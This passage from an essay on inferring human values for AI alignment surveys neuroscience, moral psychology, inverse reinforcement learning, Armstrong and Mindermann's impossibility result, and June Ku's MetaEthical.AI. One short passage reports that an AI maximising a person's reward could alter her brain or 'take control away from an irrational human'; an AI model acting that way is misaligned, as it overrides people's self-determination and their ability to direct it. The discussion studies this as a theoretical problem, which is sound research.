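Biologists have had much of the hardware-level description of Porter's test case, the worm *C. elegans*, since 1986, when they published a nearly complete wiring diagram of its nervous system. Nobody has been able to derive from that diagram a statement of what the worm wants.

Part of the trouble is that the diagram shows which neurons connect but not how strongly, and often not whether one neuron excites or inhibits the next. It also omits the chemical signals through which neurons influence cells they do not touch. In 2023, physicists at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from those expected from the wiring, partly because of these chemical signals.

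Better measurements could fill those gaps, and a simulated worm might one day move exactly like a real one, but people could still dispute what it wants. A worm that has lived with plenty of food at 20 °C will crawl towards 20 °C on a plate that is warm at one end and cool at the other. If it goes hungry at that temperature, the preference fades. Perhaps the worm wants to be at 20 °C until hunger changes its tastes. Or perhaps it wants food all along, and hunger changes something like its belief about where food is. If the food is now at 25 °C, a worm-friendly AI would keep the worm at 20 °C on the first reading and move it to 25 °C on the second. Formal proofs show that human behaviour leaves the same kind of ambiguity.

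Porter could reply that the algorithm will settle the matter. If the worm's neurons store a link between temperature and food separately from any signal of hunger, then the word "belief" refers to something in the worm. This is a reasonable hope, but someone still has to decide what would count as a want in a worm. A starving mother worm may stop laying eggs, and her young then hatch inside her and eat her. Biologists can trace the mechanism and explain how it helps her genes survive without showing that she wants it to happen.

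### Value signals and habits

In primates, neuroscientists have found something that looks more like a utility function. Economists had long claimed only that people behave *as if* they were maximising utility. Muehlhauser and Helm reported in 2012 that experimenters had since located neurons whose firing rates track the subjective expected value of each action the animal is considering. Depending on the situation, the brain picks either the action with the highest value at the moment of choice or the first action whose value reaches a threshold. Because firing rates are noisy, an animal can choose differently between the same options on different occasions.

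These signals fall far short of a list of what someone values. They concern only the options under consideration, and researchers did not know how the brain selects those options or where it stores value before combining it with probability. The signals also shift with a reference point, such as what the person is looking at or already owns. If a mug's value rises when it becomes mine, someone has to decide which of the two readings to use before a scan can show what the mug is worth to me.

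Asking people to explain their choices is no substitute for studying how they make them. In one experiment that Muehlhauser and Helm describe, researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. When handing over the chosen photograph, the researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to swap it for the other one. Very few of the men noticed the swap, and the rest readily explained a choice they had not made. Some praised the woman's smile, although they had picked the photograph of a solemn-faced woman.

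A further complication is that the brain seems to value actions in more than one way. *Model-free* learning builds up a table of how well each action has turned out in the past. *Model-based* choice uses a picture of how the world works to predict what an action will lead to this time. As *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* explains, the table is quick to consult but goes wrong when circumstances change, because experience has to correct its entries bit by bit. A standard rule for the correction is

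*V* ← *V* + α(*r* − *V*),

where *V* is the stored value of an action, *r* is the latest reward and α is the learning rate. Suppose a girl's parents scold her whenever she hits her brother, which she experiences as a reward of −1. If α is 0.5 and *V* starts at 0, three scoldings take it to −0.5, −0.75 and −0.875. One day there is a wasp on her brother's back. Her model of the world predicts that a slap would spare him a sting, but her stored value for hitting him is still −0.875.

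Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, compared these two systems with two traditions in ethics. Consequentialism judges acts by their outcomes, as model-based choice does. Deontology judges the acts themselves, and the other system likewise uses a table of stored values attached directly to acts. Crockett added a third system, which responds to rewards and punishments by reflex. Fiery Cushman, a psychologist at Harvard, developed a similar account.

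Muehlhauser and Helm suggested that people may contradict themselves because several systems compete, and that they might endorse only the planning system if they understood their brains better. Researchers might then find a "hidden" utility function in the planning system and ignore habits as "blind" and "stupid". But Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, found that people relied more on model-free learning when learning to avoid harming someone else than when protecting themselves. Discarding the habitual system could therefore discard much of people's reluctance to hurt one another. Someone who never thinks of cheating a friend, because the idea feels bad, may well prefer on reflection to stay that way.

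### Rules, imagined crowds and imagined bargains

Psychologists have found philosophers' trolley cases a convenient test for theories of moral judgement. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can throw a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, she can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people accept throwing the switch and reject pushing the man, though in both cases one person dies and five are saved.

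Cushman and Crockett explain the difference by past experience, in which pushing people has turned out badly and throwing switches has not. John Mikhail, a legal scholar at Georgetown University, offers a different explanation, modelled on Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar. He thinks people apply an unconscious moral grammar, just as speakers follow rules of syntax that they cannot state. The mind first puts the events of a story in order and works out what causes what. It then marks the effects as good or bad, and sorts them into the agent's goals, the means to those goals and side effects. Finally it applies rules that resemble legal ones, such as a ban on deliberately striking someone without consent. In the footbridge case, the blow to the man is a means of stopping the trolley. In the switch case, the death is a side effect, which the grammar permits if the good is large enough and there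 is no better option.

Both theories predict the usual verdicts, but they have different implications for idealisation. People might drop their objection to pushing if they understood that it came from an out-of-date habit, but they might keep it if they were applying a rule against using people as means. An AI that copied only the verdicts could not tell which explanation was correct.

Stored values and a fixed grammar both have trouble with new acts that are harmless individually. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) studied cases in which an act harms nobody if one person does it but harms everyone if many people do. In the main example, 20 holidaymakers fish in a lake, and John wants to use a powerful new hook that has come on the market. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three people use the hook, but the fish population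 will collapse if more than seven do.

The researchers proposed that people judge John by asking what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do the same. This differs from asking what would happen if everyone did it, a test that would make it wrong to become a dentist. What matters is the number *n* of people who would use the hook if they thought it permissible. The probability that someone judges John's act acceptable is

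*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(τ(*U*(0) − *U*(*n*)) + β)),

where *U*(*n*) is the total utility if *n* people use the hook, τ is how strongly utility affects the judgement, and β is a general leaning towards approval or disapproval. Take τ = 1, β = 0 and *U*(0) = 0. If two people are interested and would gain 1 unit between them, *P* is about 0.73. If ten are interested and the resulting collapse would cost 3 units, *P* falls to about 0.05. The other interested people will not actually use the hook, so a theory that looks only at the real consequences of John's act gives the same answer both times.

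When the researchers first asked people to assess explanations of why such acts are wrong, 77 per cent of responses accepted "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad". Only 20 per cent accepted that the act harmed someone, and 32 per cent that it was unfair. On its own this is weak evidence about how people reach their judgements, since the men with the swapped photographs also found their explanations convincing. The fishing experiments are stronger evidence because they vary *n* and measure people's verdicts. Levine and colleagues concluded that these experiments ruled out models based on fixed rules, on real outcomes or on the number of people who disapprove. They also found signs of universalisation in children, whereas the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had thought it usually required training in philosophy. They don't present universalisation as the only way people make moral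 judgements, or even the main one.

### One theory behind the methods

A list of these methods would not explain how people choose among them. *Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and Tenenbaum, 2024) proposes that they are all ways of approximating an ideal agreement. Contractualism is the family of moral theories that base morality on agreements from which everyone benefits. In principle, the right act is the one that everyone affected would agree to if they could negotiate with full information and unlimited time. Since they rarely can, people use short cuts. They follow a rule, imagine the negotiation, or ask what would happen if everyone felt free to act that way, and they put in more effort when it is likely to be worthwhile. In Marr's terms, the ideal agreement belongs to the computational level and the short cuts to the algorithmic level.

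Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, turned this theory into a proposal for machines. They suggest that an AI choose the method *m* that maximises the expected value of

Δ*u*₁(*x*ₘ) × … × Δ*u*ₙ(*x*ₘ) − *C*(*m*, *x*ₘ).

Here *x*ₘ is the arrangement the method produces, each Δ*u* is how much one of the *n* people gains from it compared with not cooperating, and *C* is the cost of using the method. Multiplying the gains favours even shares. For example, gains of 4 and 4 give 16, while gains of 9 and 1 give only 9, even though their sum is larger.

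The subtraction makes the ranking of options depend on the units of utility. Suppose that simulating a negotiation between two people gives gains of 4 and 4, with 5 subtracted for the simulation, for a score of 4 × 4 − 5 = 11. Following a rule gives gains of 4 and 3 with nothing subtracted, so it scores higher, at 12. Now measure one person's utility in units half the size, which doubles that person's numbers. The negotiation then scores higher, at 32 − 5 = 27 against 24 for the rule. Nothing about the two people has changed, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves the unit of utility arbitrary. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as one possible formalisation, and a finished version would need a principled way to set the units.

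They also tested the idea on language models, using 240 situations an AI agent might face, such as whether to open an unreachable colleague's protected file. In half of them, the act that would benefit everyone involved breaks a common rule. Models told to reason from rules did poorly on that half and well on the other. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but produced the most text, and models told to choose a method first came in between. The researchers had written the correct answers themselves to match the contractualist ideal, so the scores show that models can follow the theory, not that it is true of people or that its answers are right.

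Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Resource rational moral judgment*, found that people were more likely to go beyond a general rule and reason with more effort when the stakes were higher. But *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) argues that mental capacity alone does not determine which method people use, partly because habitual choices persist. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, points out that the theory does not easily explain why people think it wrong to torment a dog, which cannot negotiate, or to poison land that nobody will live on for two centuries. Lieder, Cheung and Maier, in *What is Morality for?*, set contractualism against a consequentialist account of what morality is for. Psychologists therefore still disagree about the computational level, where a theory should be easiest to state.

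### Prediction without explanation

A different approach is to collect a very large number of human choices and train a machine to predict them. Binz, Akata and colleagues did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They wrote out 160 psychological experiments as plain text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 further on this text to produce a model called Centaur. They set aside a tenth of the participants for testing.

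Centaur predicted those people's choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one experiment. The typical probability it assigned to the choice a person actually made was about 64 per cent, against 57 per cent for the specialised models (average negative log probabilities of 0.44 and 0.56). Centaur also did well on several kinds of experiment absent from its training, including one on moral dilemmas. Although it had learned only from behaviour, its internal activity predicted brain scans better than Llama's did.

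Friendly AI would need more than this impressive ability to predict choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, pointed out that predicting someone's next choice from their previous ones is much easier than behaving like them. In one of their tests, one slot machine pays out 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, and after 50 rounds the odds swap. A crude model that usually repeats the last choice will predict most of a person's moves, because people mostly stick with the same machine, but it never adapts to the swap when it plays by itself. Centaur adapted only weakly when it played by itself, and in some runs it stayed with the same machine long after the swap. Binz and colleagues had run a few such simulations and found that Centaur earned about as much as people did in a different gambling task. Namazova and colleagues found that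 Centaur used a different strategy in that task, because it did not explore more when it had more rounds left, whereas people do. These differences matter for idealisation, which would have to run a model of a person in circumstances where there are no real choices to copy.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions in four experiments with an order always to answer "J". Centaur still predicted the human answers better than the specialised models did, which Liu and Ding took as a sign that it relies on statistical patterns and does not understand the task. The test is less damaging than it sounds, since the transcript showed that people were not answering "J" every time, and a good predictor would use that information. It is more troubling that Centaur still beat the specialised models in two of the four experiments when given only the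 earlier choices.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) object to the whole approach in *Not Even Wrong*. They argue that a theory of memory should rule some results out, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones, but Centaur could learn to predict such data just as readily if someone trained it on them. They call Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition. This objection is serious for Porter because he needs the parts of the algorithm, and Centaur is another network whose parts nobody has labelled.

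Even so, a good predictor can help researchers find an explanation. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, had AI agents invent theories of how people choose between two products on the basis of several ratings. Over 25 rounds, the agents designed experiments, ran them on Centaur in place of people, and rewrote whichever of two rival theories did worse. In the best theory, a person checks the most reliable rating first and stops if the difference is striking enough, but otherwise weighs all the ratings together. On data from ten experiments with real people, this theory's error was 0.021, against 0.110 and 0.161 for the two textbook theories the agents had started from. Theories the same system developed from those human experiments did only slightly better, at 0.018.

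This is an algorithmic explanation that a person can read, and the run took roughly a day on one graphics processor. Parts of the programme may therefore take less time than the generation Porter estimated. But choices between products give the agents clear data to fit, and it is harder to say what data would show that a theory of someone's moral self-correction was right.

### Judgements about how to judge

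Research on this last subject has barely begun. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, the closest work so far, reports four experiments. It proposes that the brain has a control system that decides when to follow a moral rule and when to weigh costs against benefits, and that this system learns from results. On this account, someone whose rule-breaking turns out well will trust rules less next time.

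This is a judgement about how to judge, but it may not be the kind Porter wanted. A driver who runs a red light to get a patient to hospital, and happens to hit nobody, may trust rules less afterwards. If she thought about it, she would probably agree that luck is a poor reason to change her mind. Her brain would then contain a process that revises her judgements and a view that this process is unreliable. A theory of her standards would have to include both.

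The mathematician Will Sawin suggested a tidier account, which Muehlhauser discussed in a 2011 post, *Why study the cognitive science of concepts?*. Every healthy brain might contain much the same "ought function". It would take in basic moral beliefs, such as that causing pain to infants is forbidden, apply logical principles, such as that nothing is both permissible and forbidden, and output particular verdicts that help to produce behaviour. People could not inspect the function directly, but they would all mean the same thing by "ought".

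Muehlhauser thought this was probably false, and research on concepts shows why. Since the 1970s psychologists have found that people often classify things by how closely they resemble typical examples. People recognise robins as birds faster than they recognise penguins as birds, and few everyday concepts have a definition that fits every case. If "good" works the same way, neuroscientists could describe how the brain uses it without finding a definition a programmer could use. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, also deny that the brain has a special moral faculty. In their view it builds moral judgements from general-purpose processes that always involve feeling, so a utility function needs to include who is judging, what act led to the outcome, and when.

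An untidy concept does not rule out a formal specification, since a trained network can be exact without containing a definition. But like Hibbard's recogniser of happiness, such a network may go wrong in strange cases. Even if Sawin were right, his proposal would help less than it seems to, because someone would still have to supply the disputed moral premises for a function made up of logical principles, as they would for deontic logic.

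### From description to what is right

The oldest objection to the programme is that even if psychologists overcame all these difficulties, they would know what people think is right, not what is right. A perfect psychologist in the eighteenth century could have explained why many slave owners had clear consciences without showing that slavery was permissible.

Psychologists often borrow in the opposite direction. Le Pargneux (2025), in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, defends using philosophers' theories of what people ought to do as starting points for theories of how they think, partly because evolution may have shaped human minds to solve problems of cooperation well. This is harmless because experiments can show when the borrowed theory fails, but no experiment can show when an inference from how people think to what they ought to do fails. The philosopher Selim Berker made a related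 point in 2009 about attempts to discredit some moral intuitions with brain scans. Learning that an intuition comes from a quick emotional process counts against it only if one already has a view about which features of an act matter morally. Muehlhauser and Helm's plan to ignore "stupid" habits also needs a premise of this kind.

A defender of Porter can reply that he isn't trying to derive an "ought" from an "is". The builders of a Friendly AI already want it to serve human beings by human standards. They don't have to prove that it ought to, and they need science only to find out what those standards are. The machine also wouldn't be stuck with people's present opinions. Many slave owners also believed that they should treat like cases alike and should not deceive themselves about the facts. Applied consistently, those standards might have condemned slavery without appeal to any outside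 standard.

This reply answers the logical objection, but it implies that if someone's deepest standards endorse cruelty, the idealised version of that person will too. Philosophers who believe that morality binds everyone, whatever their psychology, will say that a machine guided by that idealised version has the wrong goal. Others will say that there is no further standard for it to meet. A better description of the brain would not settle this metaethical dispute.

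The reply also assumes that the brain's standards form a single set. A slave owner might have valued both consistency and loyalty to his family's way of life. A description of his mind could show which value usually prevailed, and perhaps that this changed when he was tired or among friends, but not which value should correct the other. Porter could leave that decision to whatever process the man's brain used to settle such conflicts. But if that process learns from how things happen to turn out, two men who began with the same values could have different ideals because one had been lucky.

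## Would a complete model of a brain settle what its owner values?

Suppose an AI could predict what a particular man would do in every situation he might face. It could predict that he will light a cigarette, but it would still have to work out whether he wants the cigarette or wants to give up smoking and keeps failing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that no amount of data about behaviour can settle the question without further assumptions, even though people make such judgements about one another all the time.

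### Learning wants from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each act in each situation, and a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In *inverse* reinforcement learning, the machine instead watches somebody act and looks for a reward function that would explain what they do. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for this in 2000. Its advantage over plain imitation is that goals carry over to new circumstances. A machine that has worked out that a driver wants to get home quickly and safely can take roads the driver has never seen, and may drive better than the driver.

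To get from acts to wants, the algorithm needs an assumption about how people turn wants into acts. The simplest is that they always choose the best act. A popular weaker assumption is that they are *noisily* rational, so that the probability of an act *a* grows with its value *V*:

*P*(*a*) ∝ exp(*V*(*a*)).

Under this rule, someone who values smoking at 1 and not smoking at 0 accepts about 73 per cent of the cigarettes he is offered. Inference based on the rule works well when people slip occasionally, but badly when they slip systematically. Suppose a man wants to give up but accepts all 20 cigarettes he is offered in a day. The algorithm compares the hypothesis that he prefers smoking by 1 with the hypothesis that he prefers not smoking by 1. Each cigarette he accepts multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by *e*, or about 2.7, so 20 cigarettes multiply them by *e*²⁰, or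 about 485 million. The algorithm therefore assigns a probability of almost 1 to the hypothesis that he prefers to smoke.

Researchers have written versions that look for particular biases, such as impatience, but they have to name those biases in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether a machine could learn both what a person wants and how rational the person is without such a list.

### Three readings of one person

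They divide a person into two parts. The reward function *R* represents what the person wants. The *planner* *p* is everything that turns those wants into acts, including skill, bias and blunders. Mathematically, a planner takes in a reward function and returns a policy π, which specifies what the person does in each situation. A pair (*p*, *R*) is *compatible* with the person's behaviour if

*p*(*R*) = π.

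Armstrong and Mindermann make the machine's task as easy as possible by assuming it has a complete description of π. No further observation or experiment could add information about what the person would do.

Suppose Rosa always drinks coffee in the morning and tea in the evening. The three readings below all fit her mornings, and they fit her evenings too if the drinks are swapped.

| Reading of Rosa | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | Her planner | What a helpful robot would bring |
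|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the highest reward | Coffee |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the lowest reward | Tea |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes coffee whatever the rewards are | Anything |

Nothing Rosa does conflicts with the anti-rational reading, absurd as it sounds. Any reward function is compatible with her behaviour. For example, a planner that ignores its input and always returns her actual policy satisfies *p*(*R*) = π whether *R* represents a love of tigers or a wish that every tiger should die.

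*Regret*, the gap between the highest obtainable reward and the reward the machine obtains, measures how much harm this ambiguity can do. Using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy, there is some reward function for which the machine's regret is at least half the worst possible. Suppose a robot must bring Rosa either coffee or tea, and her rewards can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. If it brings coffee, she may value coffee at −1 and tea at 1, which gives the maximum regret of 2. If it tosses a coin to choose, its expected regret is at most 1, and no other method guarantees less. Even complete knowledge of Rosa's behaviour would not improve this guarantee if the robot assumed nothing about her planner.

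### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a habit known as Occam's razor. The theory that Rosa is anti-rational seems like a contrived one that the razor should rule out. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea by measuring each pair's complexity as the length of the shortest program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

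Suppose the shortest description of Rosa's policy, meaning everything she would ever do, takes a billion bits. A compatible planner and reward function together produce that policy, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than a billion bits. Each of the three readings in the table needs only the policy and a few lines of code, such as "reward 1 for whatever the policy does, and 0 for anything else". All three are therefore about as short as a compatible pair can be, and the pair that correctly describes Rosa can't be much shorter.

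Armstrong and Mindermann think the true pair takes longer to describe. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A pair that treats this as a bias has to specify how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to include answers to questions on which people disagree. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People also differ over which choices are rational in certain gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. These are good reasons to expect a long description, but Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim as a conjecture.

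Their argument about opposites doesn't depend on it. Take the true pair, whatever it is. Turn every like into a dislike of the same strength, and replace the planner *p* with −*p*, defined by −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). The two reversals cancel:

−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π.

The reversal leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a few characters to the program, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what Rosa wants from the exact opposite.

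Three possible repairs each have a problem. One is to penalise slow programs as well as long ones, but the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy, and a programmer can rewrite the other two to run as fast. Another is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This rules out all three readings in the table, but not a reading that combines two of them, using the indifferent reading for half of Rosa's situations and the rational reading for the rest. A third is to choose a programming language in which the true pair is very short. Such languages exist, but a programmer would already have to know the true pair to pick one.

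All the readings make the same predictions, so an AI that only had to predict Rosa would not need to choose between them. A helpful AI would need to choose, because it would keep the reward function and discard the planner, so as to pursue her goals without repeating her mistakes. Even a perfect version of Centaur, the model trained on millions of human choices, would not separate a person's reward function from their planner.

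Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as an instance of the gap between "is" and "ought". In the argument about slave owners, the gap was between what people value and what is right. Here there is already a gap between the facts about a person's brain and what she values, since even the claim that Rosa values coffee needs a premise about how rational she is.

### What the inside of a brain adds

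People do work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, because they concern what counts as approximately rational behaviour and which wants are likely. They hoped that a few would be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data. One possible starting point is the widespread agreement about when somebody is being irrational. Another is to assume that people are close to noisily rational and use data to find where they are not.

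They also suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision, and illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has a full house, kings and tens, and only two more tens in Bob's hand would beat her. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and think she will win, or she may want Bob, think he will win, and hope to flatter him by letting him win big. In this situation the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, yet both lead her to call.

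Reading Alice's algorithm could separate them. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But this works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance. A programmer's labels make that easy to believe, but neurons have no labels, so someone has to work out which patterns of activity represent Bob's hand. This is the problem of symbol grounding, or how symbols inside a system come to mean things outside it.

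A complete brain model therefore offers more than a complete record of behaviour, but it still has to be interpreted. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, once asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help. Byrnes guessed that it would help only if one also had a function that took a snapshot of the brain and returned its beliefs, preferences and biases.

Even with that function, the AI would need to know how it may act on it. Suppose Rosa's choices give her 40 units of her true reward, and perfect choices would give her 60. An AI that maximised her reward could gain 20 units by altering her brain so that she always chose perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that a robot serving human preferences as well as possible "would take control away from an irrational human". They note that their formalism does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. If Rosa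 cares about making her own decisions, her reward function has to include that.

### June Ku's specification

The most complete attempt to write the function Byrnes described is MetaEthical.AI, a program that June Ku (2019) introduced in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*. Ku, who came to the problem from academic philosophy, called the project "AIXI for Friendliness". AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent, which no real computer could run. Ku's program also assumes unlimited computing power. It takes a complete low-level model of the world and of the adult human brains in it, and returns a utility function for an AI. Ku wrote it in setlX, a programming language based on set theory, so that a compiler would catch some of the vagueness that can go unnoticed in philosophical prose.

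Ku's *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019) outlines the program, beginning with causal models based on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. These models specify which variables influence which others and how. They can be used to predict the effects of interventions, such as what a brain would do if one signal were stronger. Ku needs such predictions because most of the situations that interest Ku will never occur.

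The next step, which Porter left to neuroscience, is to find each brain's decision algorithm. An *implementation function* translates states of the brain into states of the algorithm. The program can let the brain run for a moment and then translate the result, or translate first and then let the algorithm run. Both must lead to the same decision. For Alice, this means something in her brain must change whenever her estimate of the cards changes, and must affect her bet in the right way.

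Many algorithms could pass that test, so Ku chooses among them by four further standards:

- *Compression*: the algorithm should give a short summary of how the brain changes from one state to the next.
- *Coherence*: its degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability and fit its own picture of what causes what.
- *Rationality*: its acts should serve its preferences, including its preferences about what to prefer.
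- *Ambition*: it should explain as much of the brain's activity as possible.

These standards count against all three degenerate readings of Rosa. The anti-rational reading fails the standard of rationality. The indifferent reading explains none of her acts by her wants, and the rational reading gives every act its own reward, so it hardly compresses anything. Ku's standards are what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions.

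Those assumptions are plausible, but they can lead to wrong conclusions about what someone values. A man who buys a lottery ticket every week may overestimate his chances, or he may enjoy dreaming about the prize. A program that favours rational interpretations will tend to choose the second explanation. If the first is true, an AI that accepted the program's conclusion would buy him more tickets when it should have told him the odds. Compression might favour the first explanation instead, if the same error about probability explained other things he does. The choice depends on how much weight each standard gets, and a brain scan does not contain those weights.

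The algorithm's states also have to refer to something. Ku starts with sensory states that refer only to their own occurrence, and builds other concepts from them using logic and causation. A brain can then represent a cup as, roughly, the cause of certain sights and sensations. Ku tries in this way to solve the grounding problem in the poker example without anyone labelling the neurons by hand.

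### From what Fred wants to what he would want

So far the program has found only present preferences. Ku wants a person's *rational utility function*, the one their decision algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions about what to value and how to decide, and avoided unrelated distortions. This requires higher-order preferences. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred but sincerely wishes to become someone who does not hate. That wish is a higher-order preference because it concerns Fred's own preferences rather than what happens to Steve.

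Ku first tried to extract a person's higher-order standards from the brain and apply them directly, much as Porter had proposed, but later decided that brains were too messy for this. Ku's final version simulates every possible continuation of a person and combines the utility functions of the people they become. It weights each continuation by how well its changes satisfied the person's own higher-order standards, how far the person remains the same agent, and how likely the continuation is.

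To see how the weights interact, suppose they are simply multiplied, and that Fred has just three possible futures.

| Fred's future | Optimality | Identity | Likelihood | Weight | Value of killing Steve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He reflects and lets go of his hatred | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.162 | −10 |
| He goes on hating | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.140 | 5 |
| A cult remakes his personality | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 | −10 |

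The weighted average is about −3.2, so the idealised Fred opposes the killing. The cult improves his attitude but makes little difference to the average, because the man it produces is barely the same person. But if Fred had only a 5 per cent chance of letting go of his hatred and an 85 per cent chance of keeping it, the average would be about +1.6, and the idealised Fred would favour killing Steve. These numbers are invented, and averaging is only a stand-in for the social welfare function Ku uses to combine the futures. Still, it is hard to see why a person's standards should count for less because he is unlikely to live up to them. A specification like this needs to keep likelihood from overwhelming the other two weights.

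Two steps remain. The first translates each person's values from their private concepts into facts about the world, which Ku calls finding their *extension*. Anna and Ben may both want "my child" to be safe, but they mean different children. Once the program has replaced the phrase with the child each parent means, it can compare how Anna and Ben rank the same possible worlds. The second step uses a social welfare function to combine everyone's rankings by choosing something like their centre of gravity, and the result is the AI's goal.

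### Objections and replies

Much of the discussion of MetaEthical.AI took place on LessWrong, an online forum. One reader expected the code to contain steps that nobody knew how to carry out, and pointed to the line that maps each brain to "its rational self's values". Ku replied that only Kolmogorov complexity was uncomputable, and that a finite approximation could replace it. The rest could in principle run, though it might take "super-duper exponentially exponential" time. About 42 per cent of the procedures, mostly the easier ones, had automated tests, because a program meant for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on an ordinary one.

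This answers the complaint that the code contains blanks, but the approximation can still affect the result. A practical compression program can miss patterns that a better one would find, so two programs might attribute different decision algorithms to the same brain. Automated tests can show that a procedure does what Ku intended, but not that the philosophy is right.

A harder question was how the program would tell a distortion from a taste, since one person's bias may be another's taste. Ku defined distortions as changes in value that do not come from satisfying the person's higher-order standards. Noise, bias and mere association would usually count. This definition does not require a list of biases, but it is very broad. Someone who comes to love jazz because a friend kept playing it has changed by association, and few people would want an AI to treat that as a defect. The same reader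 objected that distortions account for much of what makes people different. Ku expected people's standards to overlap because of their shared evolution, without being identical, and added that one standard can give different results for different people if it takes account of what each is already like.

Another reader worried that competition for status shapes much of people's moral views, and that some people might want to freeze their views to protect their position. Ku answered that conscious desires matter little unless they meet the standards people implicitly use when they reflect. On this view, the wish to freeze one's views is just another preference, and it may not meet those standards. Ku thought status games were a greater danger for the rival design by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, because it simulates whole people with all their biases. But Ku's final version also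 simulates continuations of whole people, so its protection against their biases depends on the weights, including the one that measures distortion.

The combining step had a more technical flaw, because the program ranked outcomes from best to worst without assigning them numbers. A reader asked how it would choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. The robot carrying medicine shows why a ranking is not enough. If its programmers raise the score for delivery tomorrow from 6 to 8, the three outcomes keep their order, but the robot should now take the valley road, since its score of 8 is higher than the mountain road's 7. Ku accepted the point and planned to rank lotteries over outcomes instead of the outcomes themselves, which is where von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts.

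The same reader noticed that the compromise depends on how the AI divides the world into outcomes. Suppose Anna prefers a museum to a park, Ben prefers the park, and we measure their disagreement by counting the pairs of outcomes they rank in opposite orders. They disagree about one pair. If the AI now distinguishes a park with a north gate from a park with a south gate, they disagree about two pairs, although neither cares about gates or has changed their mind. Ku replied that this first version assumes an ontology, a list of the kinds of things in the world, perhaps from an oracle or from the AI's own model. Ku's program therefore assumes that a major part of the problem has already been solved.

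A different critic doubted that values are in the brain at all. In a simple thermostat, a metal spring opens and closes a switch. The thermostat seems to aim at warmth if the switch controls a heater and at coolness if it controls an air conditioner, though the spring behaves identically in both cases. Similarly, an AI might draw different conclusions about human values if it first met people who had wires feeding pleasure into their brains than if it first met hunter-gatherers.

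Ku agrees that what a concept picks out depends on the world, but holds that brains contain the rule that picks it out. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may apply to exactly the same animals and still differ in meaning, because their rules differ. Unlike the animals, the rules are inside the head and can explain behaviour. This is a good answer for people, who have elaborate concepts of external things. It is less convincing for a thermostat or a worm, which may contain no rule that separates warmth from the effects of a heater.

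The critic also asked what makes one description of a brain better than another, since a being that could track every particle would predict people perfectly without mentioning beliefs or desires. Ku replied that physical states really are beliefs and desires when they play the right role, whether or not an observer needs the words. But several descriptions may assign the roles about equally well, as with the man and his lottery tickets, and Ku then uses the four standards to choose between them. Ku hoped that an advanced version could check whether the theory in its code matched what people mean by "ought", and revise itself if not.

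### Vanessa Kosoy's superimitation

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy (2023) proposes physicalist superimitation, a plan that depends less on philosophy of mind and more on a general theory of agents. A superimitator works out what a person is trying to achieve and then pursues it much better than they could, whereas an ordinary imitator does what the person does.

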